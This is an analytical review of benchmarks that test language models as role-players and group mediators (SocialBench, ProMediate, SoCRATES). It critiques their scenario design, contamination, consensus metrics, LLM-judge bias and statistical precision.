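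Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that the questionnaires were partly to blame. Even in people, broad traits such as agreeableness only weakly predict specific behaviour, with correlations rarely above 0.2. So they asked 11 models about their intentions in the specific task ahead, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. Broad traits predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour, but stated intentions had an average correlation with it of 0.40 over three tasks when the questions and the task were in the same conversation, about as high as in people.

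The link was much weaker when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. It persisted for honesty but broke down for a conformity test modelled on Asch's experiments. The models' behaviour on that test was not at all consistent from one conversation to another, whereas their behaviour on a test of implicit bias was almost perfectly consistent. A single script is therefore a poor way to measure whether a model gives way to a group, because the model may behave differently if something else precedes the question.

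Testers could make better use of scripts by putting the same model through many different lead-ups to the same quarrel and seeing how much its choice varies. If it mediates after almost all of them, that is much better evidence of a tendency than one choice in one conversation.

### Choosing a good line and writing one

Recognising a tactful reply among four is easier than thinking of one, and SocialBench's sharply contrasting wrong options make it easier still.

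Other benchmarks show how much the options can reveal. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that accuracy from the answer options alone reached 93% on GoldenSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. That task is worryingly similar to choosing a character's next line. Accuracy reached 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing would score 50% because each question has two options.

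*BenchMarker* (2026) looks for questions that can be answered from the options alone by showing three strong models just the options and taking a majority vote. It also considers how the models reached their answers. Questions that models got right from the options were much easier than the rest, while questions with an actual shortcut were, if anything, slightly harder. A correct answer from the options alone is therefore a reason to inspect a question, but doesn't prove that the question is bad.

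For SocialBench, the same check would mean hiding both the profiles and the conversation. If accuracy stayed well above 25%, the model would be getting the answer from something in the options. The wrong answers would also be useful, because a model that kept choosing the friendliest line without any context would be showing its own tendency.

A large gap between two models' multiple-choice scores doesn't necessarily mean a large gap in their written role-play. Tang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B chose correctly for 87% of SocialBench's negative characters, while the role-play model Haruhi-Zero-7B did so for only 29%. Yet their written replies on CharacterBench scored about the same on average, 3.70 and 3.65 out of 5. CharacterBench uses different characters and doesn't focus on groups, so this comparison can't show how well either model would write a mediator's line.

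Testers can address this by letting the model write its own reply, as Taubenfeld and colleagues do. This requires an LLM judge, which makes errors of its own, but sorting a reply into one of two clearly opposed actions is easier for a judge than grading how tactful the reply is.

### The missing reaction

In a scripted dialogue, nobody responds to what the model says. If Emma tells Oliver that denying the evidence only delays action, SocialBench would give the same mark whether he then reconsidered or left the chat.

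In a short scripted dialogue, the agent doesn't have to deal with what follows from its reply, so the test can miss tendencies that may appear only over several turns. An agent might answer the first insult politely and the fifth one rudely, or propose a compromise and then drop it as soon as someone objects.

Taubenfeld and colleagues defend single-turn tests because they allow tight control, and they cite research suggesting that behavioural dispositions persist in more complex interactions. Erisken and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. They had six copies of a model discuss each moral statement for four rounds, then compared the final answers with those the model gave alone. For most models, the solo answers didn't reliably predict the group's, and the groups often moved towards the ends of the scale. Rating a moral statement isn't the same as handling a quarrel, so neither argument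 settles whether single-turn tests predict how a model mediates. Running the same model on the same dispute, once as a script and once live, would be a fairer test.

### Familiar stories and published answers

SocialBench takes some of its material from well-known books and films, including *The Great Gatsby*. A model trained on the novel or discussions of it may base its answer more on what it memorized about a character's behavior than on the scene in the test. This is a form of contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data.

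Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, tested how much a famous name helps a model play a character. In two role-play benchmarks, they replaced the character's name with a placeholder and left the rest of the description unchanged. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average score for staying consistent with its character fell from 2.88 to 2.79. Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by 0.02, and Llama-3.1-405B's didn't fall. Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant.

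These effects are small, but the method probably understates the role of memory. A profile of Harry Potter with his name removed still mentions his friends Ron and Hermione, so most models could identify him. Replacing every name and changing recognisable plot details would be a stronger test.

GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of SocialBench's dialogues and some of its characters, so no novel contains them. But Chen and colleagues put the benchmark online in 2024, and any later model may have trained on the questions and their answers. Changing the characters' names wouldn't necessarily remove that advantage. Testing recent models on new questions, written by the same method and kept private, would show whether they still score highly.

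### One writer who knows every secret

GPT-4-Turbo had every character's profile when it generated group scenes for SocialBench, whereas real people in a dispute don't know each other's private aims. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) measured what difference this makes in *Is this the real life?*. Their experiment used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful.

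The study used 90 social situations, each with two characters who had private goals, and generated the conversations in three ways. In the first, one model wrote the whole dialogue with full information about both characters. In the second, two agents took turns, each given only its own goal and secrets. In the third, the two agents were also given each other's goals and secrets, to separate the effect of having that information from the effect of having a single writer. GPT-4 scored how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10, over 450 conversations per model and method.

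| How the dialogue came about | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes both characters | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Two agents, all information shared | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Two agents, private information | 6.95 | 7.49 |

Two tasks show where the extra success came from. In one, strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. The single writer first mentioned the friend's name 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for the agents with private information. The single writer already had the answer and made a character "guess" it almost at once. On this task, agents who could see each other's information did about as well as the single writer.

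In the other task, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The single writer's characters made a deal in 94% of conversations, compared with 30% for agents with private information. Letting separate agents share information didn't close the gap in goal scores on this task, so a single writer also seems to make characters more agreeable than separate agents would.

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 dialogues by a single writer and had it play an agent with private information. It made deals 93% of the time but barely improved at tasks where the characters had to find something out from each other. The model had apparently learned to agree, with little sign of learning to negotiate.

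SocialBench's scores don't depend on whether anyone achieves a goal, so this isn't a reason to discard them. Human raters even found the single writer's dialogues more natural than the agents' dialogues, which were long-winded. But if single writers make characters too agreeable, the quarrels in SocialBench may be milder than real ones. Emma's polite disagreement about climate change would fit that. The tested model is also given the other characters' profiles, which a mediator in SoCRATES isn't given.

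Later work has partly moved away from the single all-knowing writer. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party!* (2025) compares writing a whole group conversation in one pass with writing it turn by turn. Writing turn by turn doesn't by itself hide information, because the same model can still see the whole setup. *ConvoGen* (2025) generates group conversations with several agents, so each one can be given different information.

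Zhou and colleagues also proposed a "simulation card", a short form on which researchers report how they produced their conversations and what each participant knew. They proposed it because they had to read the source code of an influential 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues to find out which method it used, as this was missing from the paper.

### How precise the percentages are

Suppose that a model answers 87% of the 606 questions about negative characters correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error is

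$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{606}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 2.7 points either way. If the model took only the 182 English questions, as several of the role-play models probably did, the margin would be 4.9 points.

However, the questions probably aren't independent. SocialBench has about 6,000 questions from 1,000 conversations, an average of six per conversation. A model that misunderstands a conversation may get several questions about it wrong. If $m$ questions share a conversation and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

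$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With six questions and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2. The 606 questions are then as informative as 303 independent ones, and the margin grows from 2.7 to 3.8 points. Both inputs are guesses for the group questions, because six is the average for the whole benchmark and nobody has published the correlation. Anyone with the individual answers could estimate the correlation or use cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for related observations. Kocielnik and colleagues use such errors when they check their main results.

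Some differences are larger than their margin of error. Qwen3-8B scores 8.5 points higher on positive characters than on negative ones, and the margin of error on that gap is about 4.5 points even if the variance doubles. But CRPO training lowered the model's score on negative characters by only 1.8 points, which could easily be noise.

A comparison between two models can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because both answer the same questions. The precision depends on how often one model is right where the other is wrong. If the model before and after CRPO training differed in this way on 6% of the 606 questions, the margin on the difference would be about 1.9 points, or 2.7 with clustering, and the drop would still be within it. The published percentages don't show how often this happened, so readers can't calculate the actual margin.

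A tester who wants a more precise estimate needs to script more quarrels. Repeating a question wouldn't help much, since models tend to give the same answer. Asking different questions about the same quarrel also has limited value. If the answers have a correlation of 0.2, six questions provide as much information as three independent ones, and no number of questions can provide more than five independent ones would.

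## How is an AI mediator tested in a live group negotiation?

In ProMediate, the mediator takes part in a whole negotiation, so the other parties can take up its remarks, argue with them or ignore them. Liu and colleagues released the test in October 2025 and reported that a mediator built on mediation theory brings competing parties closer to agreement than a generic one does, and responds faster. The version published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026 has a different subtitle but the same headline numbers. The simulation is carefully built, but the measurements are probably too noisy to support most of the comparisons between mediators.

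### Six cases from a negotiation course

The scenarios come from teaching materials that Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation sells. Students typically need two to three hours to work through one.

| Case | What the parties negotiate | Parties | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams Medical Center | A drug policy after two lawsuits | 5 | 3 |
| Hopkins HMO | Price and terms for a new antidepressant | 3 | 5 |
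| St. Francis Hospital | Extending a cost-saving scheme to the whole hospital | 5 | 4 |
| IAS | Who pays for and controls a company-wide information system | 4 | 4 |
| Flagship Airways | A reduced order for aircraft engines | 6 | 4 |
| River Basin | Sharing water during a drought | 6 | 3 |

Each topic has a list of options, and each party starts with a ranking of them. In the Williams case, for example, one party's first choice is to let physicians keep prescribing without having to consult anyone. Its second choice is voluntary consultation, and it will not accept mandatory consultation on every drug outside a physician's specialty. The parties can also propose options that aren't on the list.

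Claude Sonnet 4 plays all the parties. Liu and colleagues chose it because another model, o4-mini, rated its dialogue as more natural than the alternatives'. In each run, the parties either share one conflict mode or have none. Liu and colleagues call accommodating and avoiding parties "easy", parties without a mode "medium", and competing parties "hard".

However, the prompt also tells every party that it is willing to compromise and can adjust its persona if that helps it reach its goal. Parties labelled "competing" are therefore less stubborn than the label suggests, and this instruction probably causes some of the movement towards agreement, with or without a mediator.

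### Who speaks, and when

The mediator gets the first chance to speak at each turn. If it speaks, the parties skip that turn. Otherwise, the party most motivated to speak turns one of its private thoughts, each shorter than 15 words, into the next remark.

This method comes from the Inner Thoughts framework, which a different team, led by Xingyu Bruce Liu, developed for social chat. They based the motivation ratings on interviews with 24 people about why they had spoken up or held back in group chats. Social chat has no agenda, so ProMediate adds topics, preferences and criteria specific to negotiation.

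ProMediate comes with two mediators, and other researchers can add their own. The generic mediator has one prompt for deciding when to speak and another for deciding what to say. It should speak if the discussion stalls, for example, or if it could help resolve a disagreement, but it should stay passive if unsure.

The social mediator looks for four kinds of trouble:

- perceptual differences, where parties understand an issue differently
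- negative emotions, such as anger or distrust
- cognitive challenges, such as faulty reasoning
- communication breakdowns, such as going round in circles

The AI mediator rates its motivation to intervene from 1 to 5 and speaks if the rating passes a threshold. Before speaking, it drafts three candidate strategies, scores them and picks the best. It can draw on four styles of human mediation: asking open questions without proposing anything, assessing the strength of each side's case, improving the relationship between the parties, or pushing for a settlement.

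These mediators differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters. The social mediator has more theory in its prompts, but it also reasons more before it speaks, and its prompt sets five to seven turns as the ideal interval between interventions. A fairer test of the theory would give the generic mediator the same schedule and amount of reasoning.

### From remarks to a consensus score

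After each turn, GPT-4.1 reads the latest remark and writes a short description of the speaker's attitude to each topic. If the remark doesn't mention a topic, the speaker's previous attitude carries over.

GPT-4.1 then compares the speaker's attitudes with those of each other party. For each topic, it gives the pair a score from 0 to 1 on five dimensions:

- whether they share an overall goal
- whether they understand the problem in the same way
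- whether they accept the proposed terms
- whether their tone is cooperative and open to compromise
- whether they approach the decision in a similar way

The average of these is the pair's agreement on that topic, $A_t(i,j,m)$ for parties $i$ and $j$, topic $m$ and turn $t$. With $N$ parties and $M$ topics, the consensus score for the group is the average over all pairs and topics:

$$C_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\;\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} A_t(i,j,m).$$

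Only one of the five dimensions is about the terms of a deal. If two parties go from 0.2 to 0.7 on that dimension and nothing else changes, their agreement score rises by only 0.1. It would rise just as much if they became friendlier while keeping incompatible demands. The score can therefore rise without the parties getting closer to a settlement.

Averaging over pairs also makes it easier to overlook someone in a larger group. If Ruth and Tomas agreed completely and neither agreed with Imke at all, one of the three pairs would agree, for a score of 0.33. If five people in a group of six agreed completely and none of them agreed with the sixth at all, 10 of the 15 pairs would agree, for a score of 0.67.

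Liu and colleagues tried other ways of tracking consensus. One recorded how strongly each party preferred every option to every other, but it showed no clear trend and couldn't easily handle new options that came up in the conversation. They also tried using a single agreement score instead of five, and showing the judge its previous score. In two randomly chosen negotiations, these variants gave higher or lower values but similar trends. This is mildly reassuring, but two negotiations are few, and the comparison wouldn't reveal an error that all the variants share.

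### The five metrics

| Metric | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus change | Average consensus over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten | Higher |
| Topic-level efficiency | Change in agreement on a topic, divided by the number of turns that mention it | Higher |
| Response latency | Turns between a drop in consensus of more than 0.1 and the mediator's next remark | Lower |
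| Mediator effectiveness | Trend in agreement over the five turns after an intervention minus the trend over the five turns before it, on the same topic | Higher |
| Mediator intelligence | GPT-4.1's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well an intervention addresses the four kinds of trouble | Higher |

The first two metrics also apply to negotiations without a mediator, so researchers can compare a mediated negotiation with a matched unmediated baseline. Liu and colleagues report both metrics as percentages, where 1% equals 0.01 on the consensus scale.

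Response latency is defined in turns but reported in seconds, and the conference version's abstract still gives seconds. The numbers make more sense as turns. Liu and colleagues mention that a conversation takes one to three hours to generate. At four seconds per turn, even a one-hour conversation would have 900 turns, so a wait of about four seconds is probably shorter than a single turn. A mediator that speaks every six turns would take 3.5 turns on average to respond to a drop at a random moment, which is close to the social mediator's reported latencies of 3.0 to 5.7.

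Liu and colleagues told the social mediator to speak every five to seven turns and the other mediator to stay passive when in doubt. The social mediator responded sooner, and if the response times are measured in turns, much of its speed comes directly from its prompt.

### Results for different kinds of parties

Each figure for consensus change is an average over 30 conversations, five for each of the six cases. Both mediators run on GPT-4.1.

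| Parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74% | 20.13% | 22.59% |
| Avoiding | 17.49% | 14.31% | 13.25% |
| No assigned mode | 11.36% | 10.93% | 11.39% |
| Competing | 6.83% | 7.01% | 10.65% |

The social mediator beats the generic one by 3.6 percentage points (last row). The generic mediator barely improves on having no mediator.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the social mediator helps more in the hard setting than in the easy one, where they think it adds little. Their conclusion holds for avoiding parties but not for accommodating ones. The social mediator adds 3.8 points over no mediator when the parties compete and 3.9 when they accommodate. The gain for competing parties is larger only as a proportion of what they achieve without a mediator.

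With avoiding parties, both mediators do worse than no mediator. The social mediator lowers the score by 4.2 points, more than it raises it with competing parties, and cuts topic-level efficiency from 1.17% to 0.48%. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt a consensus that is forming without help. This is plausible for avoiding parties, who are instructed to settle the easier topics first. A mediator that brings up a difficult topic would interrupt this strategy and lower the consensus score, even if somebody had to bring up the topic eventually.

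Another possible cause is that the mediator leaves the parties fewer turns to negotiate. The length of a conversation depends on the number of parties and topics, and the parties skip a turn whenever the mediator speaks. If the mediator's turns count towards the total, a mediator that speaks every six turns takes up a sixth of the conversation, and its remarks have to be useful enough to make up for that. Liu and colleagues could measure this effect by adding a mediator that only makes neutral remarks.

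The average consensus change across the four kinds of parties is 13.6% without a mediator, 13.1% with the generic one and 14.5% with the social one. The social mediator's overall benefit over having no mediator is therefore less than one point on a 100-point scale.

### Are 30 conversations enough?

Liu and colleagues ran each case five times because the same setup can produce quite different conversations. However, their results table contains only averages, so readers can't see how much the conversations varied.

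It is still possible to work out how consistent they would have to be. If consensus change has a standard deviation of $s$ in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two averages of 30 conversations is

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{30}+\frac{1}{30}} \approx 0.26\,s.$$

To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a difference of 3.6 points has to be at least about twice its standard error, so $s$ must be below about 7 points. Scores would have to be rather consistent across conversations about six different disputes, especially with competing parties, whose consensus Liu and colleagues describe as volatile. When Yun and colleagues ran their mediators three times on the same scenarios, some averages still varied by more than five points either way. Their measure has a different scale, so this is only a rough indication.

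Both mediators faced the same six cases, so comparing them case by case would remove some of the variation. But a claim about negotiations in general would then depend on only six comparisons. A sign test, which counts only which mediator did better in each case, would give a p-value of 0.03 if the social mediator won all six cases and 0.22 if it won five.

The headline result, a 3.6-point lead for the social mediator over the generic one, also comes from the most favourable of the four settings. The lead is 2.5 points with accommodating parties and 0.5 with parties that have no assigned mode, and the social mediator trails by 1.1 with avoiding parties. With this much variation between settings, the 3.6-point lead is suggestive at best. The evidence of harm to avoiding parties is also suggestive at best, although it is a bit more credible because both mediators did worse than no mediator.

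### Judged quality and effect

The other metrics don't clearly favour the social mediator either:

| Parties | Effectiveness, generic | Effectiveness, social | Intelligence, generic | Intelligence, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 1.18% | 0.82% | 4.46 | 4.32 |
| Avoiding | 0.17% | 0.89% | 4.26 | 4.45 |
| No assigned mode | 2.01% | 0.25% | 4.29 | 4.21 |
| Competing | 1.75% | 0.59% | 4.23 | 4.32 |

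Liu and colleagues credit the social mediator with "better-targeted interventions", but by their own measure, the generic mediator's interventions were more effective in three of the four settings, including the competing one. The social mediator may still have achieved more in total there because it spoke more often.

Even more surprisingly, the social mediator's intelligence score averages 4.32 over the four settings, compared with 4.31 for the generic mediator. Interventions are scored on the same four kinds of trouble that the social mediator's prompts tell it to look for, so it should have had a large advantage. Either the extra prompting hardly changed the quality of the interventions, or the ratings can't pick up the difference.

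Liu and colleagues then checked whether interventions that GPT-4.1 scored as more intelligent were also more effective. The correlation was 0.01 (p = 0.89), so the scores did not help predict whether agreement would improve over the next five turns.

They read some of the conversations and offer two explanations. Parties may ignore or resist good suggestions, especially when competing. And good mediation often brings hidden disagreements into the open, which lowers consensus at first but makes a lasting agreement more likely. In the Microsoft Research blog post *Evaluating Proactive AI Mediators in Multi-Party Conversation with ProMediate*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues use the first explanation to argue for judging the mediator's behaviour separately from the outcome.

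Both explanations describe things that happen in real mediation. A mediator who gets Imke to say why she wants a reserve has helped, even if the group argues for the next five turns. If the second explanation is right, well-rated interventions should lead to more agreement later in the conversation. Liu and colleagues don't test this directly, but they could by comparing the ratings with consensus 20 or 30 turns later, or at the end.

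The alternative is that one or both metrics are poor. Mediator effectiveness is the difference between two trends, each fitted to only five points. If the agreement score at each turn has an independent random error of $\sigma$, the error in that difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{10}} \approx 0.45\,\sigma.$$

An error of 0.05 in each score would be quite good for an LLM judge, but it produces an error of 2.2 percentage points per turn in the measured effect of one intervention. The largest average effect in the table is only 2.0, so the noise could hide most of the correlation even if good interventions do help.

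The intelligence ratings, by contrast, vary too little. Their averages are all above 4.2 out of 5, which leaves little room to separate an excellent intervention from a decent one. Poor measurement is therefore enough to explain the lack of correlation, though the published results can't rule out that the mediators did good work whose benefits appeared later.

### What the metrics have in common

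Liu and colleagues looked for construct validity using factor analysis, a technique for finding a few hidden factors that could explain why several measurements rise and fall together. A loading is the strength of the link between a measurement and a factor, and its square is the share of the measurement's variance that the factor explains.

| Metric | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus change | 0.997 | −0.113 |
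| Topic-level efficiency | 0.802 | −0.086 |
| Mediator effectiveness | −0.023 | 0.465 |
| Response latency | −0.155 | 0.420 |
| Mediator intelligence | 0.235 | 0.249 |

The paper interprets the first factor as progress towards consensus and the second as the tempo of intervention. The first factor was almost certain to appear, because consensus change and topic-level efficiency both measure how much the same agreement scores rise. The second factor is weak, explaining only 22% of the variance in effectiveness and 18% of the variance in latency.

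Effectiveness and latency also have loadings with the same sign, so slower responses went with more effective interventions, even though the benchmark treats faster responses as better. This pattern fits the results above, where the generic mediator was slower in every setting and more effective in three of them.

After the kind of rotation that Liu and colleagues used, the squared loadings in a row should add up to at most 1, but for consensus change they add up to $0.997^2 + 0.113^2 \approx 1.007$. The two factors would therefore explain more than 100% of its variance. Statisticians call this a Heywood case, and it often means that there are too few measurements or observations to support the number of factors. Five metrics are very few for two factors, so this analysis adds little evidence that the metrics measure what their names suggest.

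### Checks by human readers

Twelve computer science students checked 60 samples, with two students rating each one. The conversations averaged 4.18 out of 5 for naturalness. The students also rated how clearly the parties expressed their conflict mode, on a scale where 4 means "clearly expressed" and 5 means so dominant that the conversation feels one-dimensional. The average was 3.61, which suggests that the parties followed their instructions without overdoing it.

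To check the consensus scores, the students read two snippets from the same negotiation and decided whether agreement had increased or decreased. Their answers matched the automatic scores with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. If increases and decreases were equally common, the two would match on about 82% of pairs. This result is decent, but the check covers only the direction of a change, and the metrics depend on its size. Yun and colleagues later compared ProMediate's scorer with expert ratings and found correlations of only 0.37 over the course of a conversation and 0.43 at the end.

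Liu and colleagues report an agreement of 0.98 between the students and GPT-4.1 on mediator intelligence. This is less impressive than it looks, because they grouped the scores before comparing them, and one of the two groupings they tried puts scores of 3, 4 and 5 together. The average scores were above 4, so almost every intervention would fall in that group, and raters could agree nearly all the time without being able to tell a good intervention from a mediocre one.

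### GPT-4.1 as mediator and judge

Liu and colleagues also ran the social mediator on three different models, using a single case:

| Metric | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus change | 8.99% | 4.71% | 9.34% |
| Topic-level efficiency | 0.37% | 0.34% | 0.74% |
| Response latency (reported in seconds) | 4.26 | 2.36 | 5.47 |
| Mediator effectiveness | 2.08% | 1.70% | 2.59% |
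| Mediator intelligence | 4.84 | 3.79 | 3.87 |

The paper calls o4-mini the best mediator, but it led GPT-4.1 in consensus change by only 0.35 points on one dispute, which is far too small a difference to rank them. The paper also suggests that o4-mini responds more slowly because it deliberates more. This would make sense if latency measured computing time, but if it counts turns, o4-mini waited more turns before speaking. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so the ranking is little help in choosing a mediator now.

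In the last row, GPT-4.1 is the judge of mediator intelligence, and it rated its own interventions almost a full point above those of the other two models. The simplest explanation is that the judge gives higher scores to interventions that resemble what it would have written. GPT-4.1's interventions may have been better, but o4-mini did at least as well on the three metrics that depend on the parties' agreement. GPT-4.1 also computes those metrics, but from the parties' remarks, which Claude wrote in every run, so a bias towards its own writing would affect them much less. Rescoring the same transcripts with judges from other companies would test this explanation cheaply.

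This bias wouldn't much affect the comparison between the generic and social mediators, since both run on GPT-4.1. It matters more for Liu and colleagues' proposal to train mediators using the ProMediate metrics as rewards. A model trained to raise its intelligence score would learn to write interventions that GPT-4.1 rates highly. Given the correlation of 0.01, there is no reason yet to expect those interventions to bring the parties closer together.

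## How much agreement does an AI mediator add, and under which conditions does it fail?

ProMediate compares mediators on six teaching cases, too few to show which kinds of dispute they handle well. SoCRATES, which Yun and colleagues released in June 2026, uses 40 disputes and tests each under 15 conditions. The best of eight AI mediators closed 34.4% of the gap between the agreement disputants reached on their own and full agreement. This is decent evidence that AI mediators can increase agreement in simulated disputes. The results about when they fail are less convincing, because some of the failures could come from how SoCRATES chooses scenarios and calculates scores.

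### Turning real disputes into scenarios

A search agent looks on the web for a well-documented conflict in one of eight domains, such as healthcare or international relations, and reports on its parties, issues and history. GPT-5.4 then turns the report into a scenario with invented names, two parties and up to four topics. Each topic has a few concrete options, and at least one topic has to be emotionally provocative.

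One healthcare scenario is adapted from the long dispute over closing Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a hospital in New York. In it, a hospital operator and a state regulator negotiate over emergency care, money for neighbouring hospitals, jobs, and whether the operator should apologise. These issues are realistic, but the conflict is much simpler than the real one, which also involved unions, a residents' coalition and the hospitals that would have to take the patients.

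Yun and colleagues then run each scenario three times without a mediator, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing both parties. They keep the scenario only if all three runs end in impasse, because a mediator deserves no credit for a dispute that would have settled anyway. They repeat this until they have five scenarios in each domain.

Every scenario runs under 15 conditions, which differ from the original in at most one factor:

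| Factor | Conditions | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None (the "general" condition) | 1 | Nothing |
| Conflict mode | 3 | The parties compete, avoid or accommodate |
| Number of disputants | 1 | A third party joins, with its own role and stances |
| History | 1 | Four earlier episodes make the background about five times as long |
| Emotional reactivity | 3 | Both parties are composed, both are reactive, or one of each |
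| Culture | 6 | Each party gets a US, Chinese or Korean profile, in every pairing |

This gives 600 runs for each mediator and 4,800 in total. Six of the 15 conditions concern culture, so culture counts for 40% of every overall average. The condition with three disputants counts for less than 7%, so the averages contain little information about larger groups.

### Three scores

The main score is consensus gain, which compares the consensus score at the end of a mediated run, $S_{\text{med}}$, with the score at the end of the matched unmediated run, $S_{\text{unmed}}$:

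$$\text{Consensus gain} = \frac{S_{\text{med}} - S_{\text{unmed}}}{1 - S_{\text{unmed}}} \times 100.$$

Suppose the budget quarrel between Ruth, Tomas and Imke ends with an agreement score of 0.40 without a mediator and 0.60 with one. The mediator closes 0.20 of the 0.60 gap to full agreement, a gain of 33%.

Intervention timeliness measures how soon the mediator speaks after consensus drops by at least 0.1 from one turn to the next. If the drop comes at turn $t_{\text{drop}}$ and the mediator's next remark at turn $t_s$, then

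$$\text{Timeliness} = \left(1 - \frac{t_s - t_{\text{drop}}}{10}\right) \times 100.$$

A mediator scores 70 if it responds at turn 15 to a drop at turn 12, and 0 if it stays silent for ten turns.

Intervention effectiveness is the share of the remaining gap that closes soon after a remark. For a remark at turn $i$,

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{S_{i+5} - S_{i-1}}{1 - S_{i-1}} \times 100.$$

If consensus is 0.40 just before the remark and 0.52 five turns after it, effectiveness is 0.12 divided by 0.60, or 20.

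Only consensus gain uses the matched baseline. Effectiveness compares consensus at two moments in the same conversation, and it might have risen between them anyway. The mediators also speak after every three to seven turns on average, so the periods being compared often overlap and the same rise can count for several remarks.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) measured human sellers' emotions before and after each mediator message in disputes with an AI buyer. To get a baseline, they had a model mark where it would have intervened in disputes without a mediator, and measured the sellers' emotions around those points. Applying the same method to SoCRATES's unmediated runs would show how much of the measured effectiveness occurs without a mediator.

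Consensus gain has a different problem because it weights a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If the unmediated run ends at 0.625 and the mediated run at 0.875, the gain is 67. If the scores are reversed, the gain is −200. A few runs with high unmediated scores can therefore dominate an average.

This may explain why Qwen3-30B, a small open model, has an average gain of −7.9 in transactional disputes (disputes over buying and selling). The other seven mediators score between 42 and 56 there, and Qwen3-30B has the highest gain of all eight in healthcare. In a scenario with four topics, ending at 0.5 instead of 0.9375 gives a gain of −700. Five such runs among the 75 in a domain would lower an average of about 41 to −8. Reporting the median gain as well would show whether a few runs like these lowered the average.

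### Scoring a topic only when it comes up

If Ruth and Tomas argue about laptops for ten turns, the agreement score on Imke's reserve should stay the same. But a judge that rates every topic at every turn may change that rating anyway, and these errors can build up over the conversation.

SoCRATES's judge, which is also DeepSeek-V3.2, instead reads the finished conversation once for each topic. It picks out the turns where the parties discuss the topic or shift position on it, and rates their agreement at each one from 1 to 5. The turns in between keep the previous rating. In an example on Yun and colleagues' project page, the judge scores one topic on only 16 of the first 39 turns.

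To check the scores, two annotators rated 1,844 short exchanges from 144 conversations. The table shows how closely three kinds of scorer matched them, as a correlation where 1 is a perfect match:

| Scorer | Throughout the conversation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| SoCRATES | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ProMediate | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Non-expert people | 0.33 | 0.53 |

The annotators, whom Yun and colleagues call experts, were graduate students with no professional negotiation experience. A researcher with academic training in negotiation and diplomacy supervised them. The annotators agreed closely with each other, so the reference ratings are at least consistent.

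The comparison somewhat favours SoCRATES's scorer. When nobody mentioned a topic, the students carried its previous rating forward, as the judge does. A scorer with a different rule would match their ratings less closely, even where its own were sensible. The ProMediate scorer in this comparison also seems to differ from the original. Yun and colleagues describe it as scoring every topic at every turn, whereas Liu and colleagues keep a speaker's previous attitude to any topic that a remark doesn't mention. The correlation of 0.37 may therefore understate how good ProMediate's own scorer is. Still, the difference between the two scorers is large, and it persisted when Qwen3-235B replaced DeepSeek as the judge (0.79 against 0.42).

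The low correlation is surprising because Liu and colleagues report, in one version of their paper, that human annotators agreed with ProMediate's scorer in 91% of 200 comparisons. But that test was much easier, because annotators only judged whether agreement rose or fell between two snippets of one negotiation, so guessing would match the scorer 50% of the time.

It is possible to work out roughly how much easier the task was. If two scorers have normally distributed scores with a correlation of $r$, the chance that they put two randomly chosen snippets in the same order is

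$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A scorer with a correlation of 0.37 would rank 62% of random pairs correctly, and one with a correlation of 0.82 would rank 81% correctly. Even SoCRATES's scorer wouldn't reach 91% on random pairs, so the pairs in ProMediate's test were probably easier than random ones. Taking both snippets from the same negotiation makes them easier to rank, because scoring the whole negotiation too generously doesn't change which snippet comes out ahead. The two tests also used different judges and conversations, so the 91% and the correlation of 0.37 can both be right.

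### Results of the 4,800 runs

The last two columns show the median gain across three runs of the general condition, and the share of the parties' turns after which the mediator spoke.

| Mediator | Timeliness | Effectiveness | Consensus gain | Gain, general condition | Speaks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.9 | 24.6 | 34.4 | 48.4 | 22.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 80.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 46.6 | 22.6% |
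| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8 | 23.1 | 31.9 | 50.0 | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.4 | 24.6 | 30.7 | 55.8 | 20.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 79.0 | 18.1 | 21.0 | 44.4 | 16.4% |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 72.0 | 19.2 | 20.4 | 35.4 | 14.6% |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 84.6 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 24.5 | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 84.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 | 40.3 | 31.1% |

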